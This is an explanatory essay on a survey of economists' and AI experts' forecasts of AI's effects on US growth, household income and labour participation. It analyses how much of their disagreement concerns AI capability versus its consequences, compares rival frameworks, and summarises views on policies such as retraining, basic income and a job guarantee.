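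The income forecast is pessimistic given the growth forecast. At the growth rates in the rapid column, the economy would be about 2.3 times its 2025 size by 2050, but the median household's income would be only 24 per cent above its 2023 level. Population growth explains part of the difference, and respondents may not have checked one answer against the other. Taken at face value, though, the two forecasts imply that most of the gains would go to people other than the typical household. The gap is wider in the AI experts' forecasts, since they expect faster growth than the economists do but a lower median income, $95,000.

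In their written explanations, economists most often said that new technologies take decades to raise productivity. They also cited ageing, trade wars, and shortages of chips and electricity. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all these obstacles.

Slow adoption explains the mild growth forecast for 2030 better than the one for 2050. If progress is rapid, economists expect generative AI to assist with 24 per cent of working hours in 2030 and 62 per cent in 2050. Yet even in that case, they expect growth in 2050 to be only about one percentage point higher than in their overall forecast. The median economist therefore seems to doubt that even widely used AI would do much for growth in 2050. This evidence is indirect, because a worker who asks a chatbot one useful question in an hour may count the whole hour as assisted.

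The median also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. For 2050 under rapid progress, the economists' typical 10th-to-90th-percentile range is 1 to 7 per cent for growth and 45.5 to 61 per cent for participation. In their pooled forecasts, the chance that participation would fall below 45 per cent is about one in seven.

### Splitting up the disagreement

Karger and colleagues compared the two kinds of disagreement by pooling the economists' forecasts and dividing up their variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. Suppose someone picks an economist at random, picks a scenario using that economist's probabilities, and then draws a growth rate from the economist's forecast for that scenario. If they repeat this many times, the growth rate will vary for four reasons.

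| Reason the results vary | Growth, 2030 | Growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what would happen in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about what would happen in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

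Disagreement about consequences accounts for 16.1 per cent of the variance in forecasts of growth in 2030, and disagreement about capability for 0.3 per cent. Disagreement about consequences is also much larger in forecasts of unemployment, household income and wealth, and among AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Karger and colleagues conclude that Cunningham was wrong. Individual forecasters' own uncertainty is larger than either kind of disagreement.

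Capability counts for so little because these economists expect rapid progress to make little difference to growth. Let p be the average probability of the rapid scenario and D the number of percentage points it adds to expected growth. The variance that comes from not knowing which scenario will occur is then

p × (1 − p) × D²

With p at 14 per cent, an effect of 1 point and an effect of 15 points give

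0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12

0.14 × 0.86 × 15² = 27

The economists' pooled growth forecasts for 2030 have a total variance of about 2.2. The scenario accounts for 0.12 of that, or roughly 5 per cent, as in the survey. If the scenario's effect were 15 points and nothing else changed, including the economists' views about AI's progress, the scenario would account for more than 90 per cent of the variance.

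Most of that 90 per cent would come from each economist's own uncertainty about the scenario. Disagreement between economists about the scenario contributes the variance of their probabilities multiplied by D², the square of the effect. The survey's 0.3 per cent implies that their probabilities for rapid progress have a standard deviation of roughly 8 percentage points. With a 15-point effect, this disagreement would add 0.08² × 15² = 1.4 to the variance, four times the 0.36 that now comes from disagreement about consequences. The two kinds of disagreement would contribute equally if the effect were about 7.5 points.

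This calculation assumes that economists would disagree no more about a 15-point effect than about a one-point effect, which is unlikely. Their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, nearly as large as the one-point effect. If that spread grew in proportion to the effect, disagreement about consequences would still be much larger than disagreement about capability. Capability becomes the main dispute only among people who expect a large effect and roughly agree on its size.

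Karger and colleagues give a worked example in which two forecasters disagree more about capability than about consequences. One gives rapid progress a 40 per cent chance and expects growth of 8 per cent if it happens and 2 per cent if it doesn't. The other gives it a 10 per cent chance and expects growth of 6 per cent and 2.4 per cent. Disagreement about capability accounts for 11 per cent of the variance, and disagreement about consequences for only 3 per cent. Cunningham could therefore be right about researchers who agree that full automation would cause explosive growth, even though he is wrong about the economists in this survey.

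In February 2026, a second group of 54 economists, from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, answered a shorter version of the questions. Their median probability for rapid progress was 20 per cent, compared with 10 per cent in the main survey, but their overall growth forecast for 2030 was the same, at 2.5 per cent. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, ten extra percentage points of probability should raise the forecast by only 0.1 points, too little to detect reliably in groups this small.

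### How far to trust the decomposition

Some of the 16.1 per cent reflects disagreement about things other than advanced AI. Respondents gave a full range of outcomes only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario, so Karger and colleagues had to infer a single combined forecast for slow and moderate progress. Differences within that combined category account for 10.5 of the 16.1 points, and the rapid scenario accounts for only 5.6. The 10.5 points include disagreements that would exist even without AI, about immigration, trade wars and other influences on American growth.

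Combining slow and moderate progress also hides some disagreement about capability. The middle half of economists' probabilities for slow progress ran from 17 to 60 per cent, and their median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 percentage points. A rough calculation from these figures suggests that about 1 per cent of the variance should be counted under capability instead of consequences. That would quadruple capability's share, but it would still be only around a tenth of the share for consequences.

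Timing is a more serious problem for the 2030 result. The growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029, while the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030. If AI reached the rapid standard in autumn 2030, it could not have affected growth in any of the five years averaged, although earlier, weaker systems could have. Even an economist who expected AI at that level to cause explosive growth might therefore forecast modest growth for that period.

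The decomposition is harder to interpret for 2050 because its scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists might both expect slow progress until then and agree that human-level AI in wide use would raise growth from 2 to 6 per cent, but one expects wide use by 2040 and the other by 2060. Their forecasts for the late 2040s would be 6 and 2 per cent, and the decomposition would count the whole difference as disagreement about consequences, although they disagree only about the date. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts AGI at 2050 if it arrives this century, so the date matters most in this period. The large 2050 figure for participation, 39.7 per cent, may include a good deal of disagreement about dates.

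Respondents may also have pictured different things under the same label. Karger and colleagues accept that one person might imagine AI that barely meets the rapid standard while another imagines AI far beyond it. They think this mattered little, because most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics. But people who made that same assumption could still have differed on how far past the threshold they imagined AI to be.

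Two features of the method probably made the consequences look milder. The survey website displayed historical data prominently beside each question, which may have drawn forecasts towards past growth rates. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10 per cent when pooling the forecasts, so that a few extreme answers would not dominate the variance. About a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of at least 10 per cent for 2050 under rapid progress, and the cap treats a forecast of 30 per cent the same as one of 10 per cent.

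Only about 3 per cent of the 4,866 experts contacted completed the survey. The economists who did were younger, less cited and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of well-known economists. Weighting the answers by experience and continent changed little, but it can't correct for any difference in opinion between people willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts and people who aren't.

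These economists expect modest growth even from AI that surpasses people at most tasks, and this is the most secure finding. The exact ratio between their disagreement about the date and their disagreement about the consequences is much less certain, and for 2050 the survey cannot properly separate the two.

### Where adoption belongs

In the survey, "consequences" means everything that happens after the capability exists, including adoption. Other writers divide the process differently, which partly explains why they disagree about what the dispute is about.

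Tawil (2026) describes three camps in *The AI Labor Debate*. The "alarmed", such as Dario Amodei and Anton Korinek, think AI could replace much white-collar work within about a decade. The "patient", including Acemoglu and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect the change to take several decades. The "excited", such as the investors Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, believe AI will create more work than it removes.

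The alarmed experts and the patient ones disagree about both capability and adoption, and evidence from early 2026 partly supports each side. On a set of professional tasks from OpenAI that took people seven hours on average, expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work as good as or better than a professional's 83 per cent of the time. On freelance projects that would take a person several days, the best system tested by March matched human quality on only 4 per cent.

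Doubts about AI's reliability are hard to classify as disagreement about the date or about the consequences. If one answer in a hundred is wrong and nobody knows which, someone has to check all hundred, and checking a financial model can take nearly as long as building it. Tawil treats unreliability as an obstacle separate from both raw ability and the reorganisation of firms. Karger and colleagues include reliability in capability, because their scenarios require AI to be as reliable as a person. By their definition, an economist who doubts AI because it invents facts is disagreeing about the date. Doubts based on hospitals' old computer systems and strict licensing rules concern the consequences.

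Both the alarmed and the more optimistic investors expect very capable AI soon. They disagree about whether new work will appear fast enough, which is clearly a dispute about consequences. Tawil gives an example for each side. A shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service tills and one attendant becomes more productive and employs fewer people. But Finnish firms that bought automated machinery between 1994 and 2018 increased employment by 23 per cent, because they used it to make new products. The shop can't sell many more groceries just because its tills are cheaper to run, whereas the Finnish firms found new customers. So the effect on jobs may differ by industry, and a forecast for the whole economy depends on which kind of firm is more common.

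Anton Shenk identifies three disputes in AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). The first is whether AI can master work with no clear measure of success, such as teaching a class of teenagers. Acemoglu expects it to get stuck on such work, while Korinek expects it to master it gradually. The second is whether regulation and liability will hold back adoption or the prospect of profit will overcome them. The third is whether AI can produce new ideas, which could raise the growth rate itself instead of giving the economy a one-off boost. Shenk calls the gap between Acemoglu's 0.71 per cent and Korinek's 18 per cent 25-fold, but Acemoglu's figure is a ten-year total and Korinek's is an annual rate, so the annual gap is about 250-fold.

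Each of these disputes can be tested. If copywriters' pay falls while nurses' and teachers' holds up, Acemoglu's distinction between easy and hard tasks looks right. Rising use of AI in hospitals would count against the view that regulation blocks it. If research output begins to grow with spending on computing instead of with the number of researchers, AI is automating discovery. In May 2026 Shenk thought the evidence favoured the sceptics, partly because fewer than 10 per cent of firms in most industries used AI. That evidence had weakened by October, when 24.6 per cent of all US firms reported using it.

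The table places the four accounts side by side.

| | Capability | Adoption | Effects once in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham | Main dispute | Minor | Minor |
| Karger and colleagues | Minor | Main dispute, together with effects | Main dispute, together with adoption |
| Tawil | One dispute, together with adoption | One dispute, together with capability | Another dispute, over new jobs |
| AI Frontiers | Which tasks AI can do, and whether it can do research | Regulation and other friction | Whether new ideas raise growth for good |

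Only Cunningham treats adoption as a minor source of disagreement, and his own collection of forecasts is evidence against that view. The accounts conflict less over capability than the table suggests, because they describe different people. The AI in published models ranges from helping with a few tasks to doing everything, so assumptions about capability explain the models' most extreme results. Surveyed economists mostly expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030 but disagree about the consequences. A survey that asked about adoption and growth separately under each level of capability, with scenarios for both 2030 and 2040, could measure disagreement over capability, adoption and growth in the same group.

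### Policy preferences

Forecasts explain surprisingly little of what people want governments to do. Karger and colleagues asked about six policies, five of which are in the table. The last column gives the economists' median forecast of how each policy would change labour force participation in 2030 if AI progress were rapid.

| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Effect on participation |
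|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% | +1 point |
| Unemployment pay at 75% of salary for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 64.0% | none |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 points |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 30.5% | 55.2% | none |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% | +2 points |

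The sixth policy was a large federal programme to speed up AI research and infrastructure. Economists thought it would raise annual growth the most, by about 0.2 percentage points.

The public forecast growth of 2.4 per cent and labour force participation of 62 per cent for 2030, close to the economists' forecasts, but was four times as likely to support a job guarantee. The economists expected a job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy, yet they supported it least. They favoured better unemployment pay, although they expected it to change neither participation nor growth, and some valued it for protecting people who lose their jobs. These preferences reflect views about cost, fairness and the role of government, which a forecast of AI would not settle.

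The survey doesn't show which policies economists would support if progress were rapid, because the question about support didn't specify a scenario. This matters most for retraining, the policy they favoured most, since several economists doubted that it could keep pace with rapid automation. Some respondents thought a basic income would then become unavoidable.

Tawil looks for measures that all three camps could accept, and suggests collecting better data on how firms use AI and running trials of wage insurance, which tops up the pay of displaced workers who take a worse-paid job. A 2024 study cited by Karger and colleagues found that wage insurance in an American programme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign trade shortened unemployment by about four months, raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000 and paid for itself. Like retraining, wage insurance can help only if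 displaced workers can find another job.
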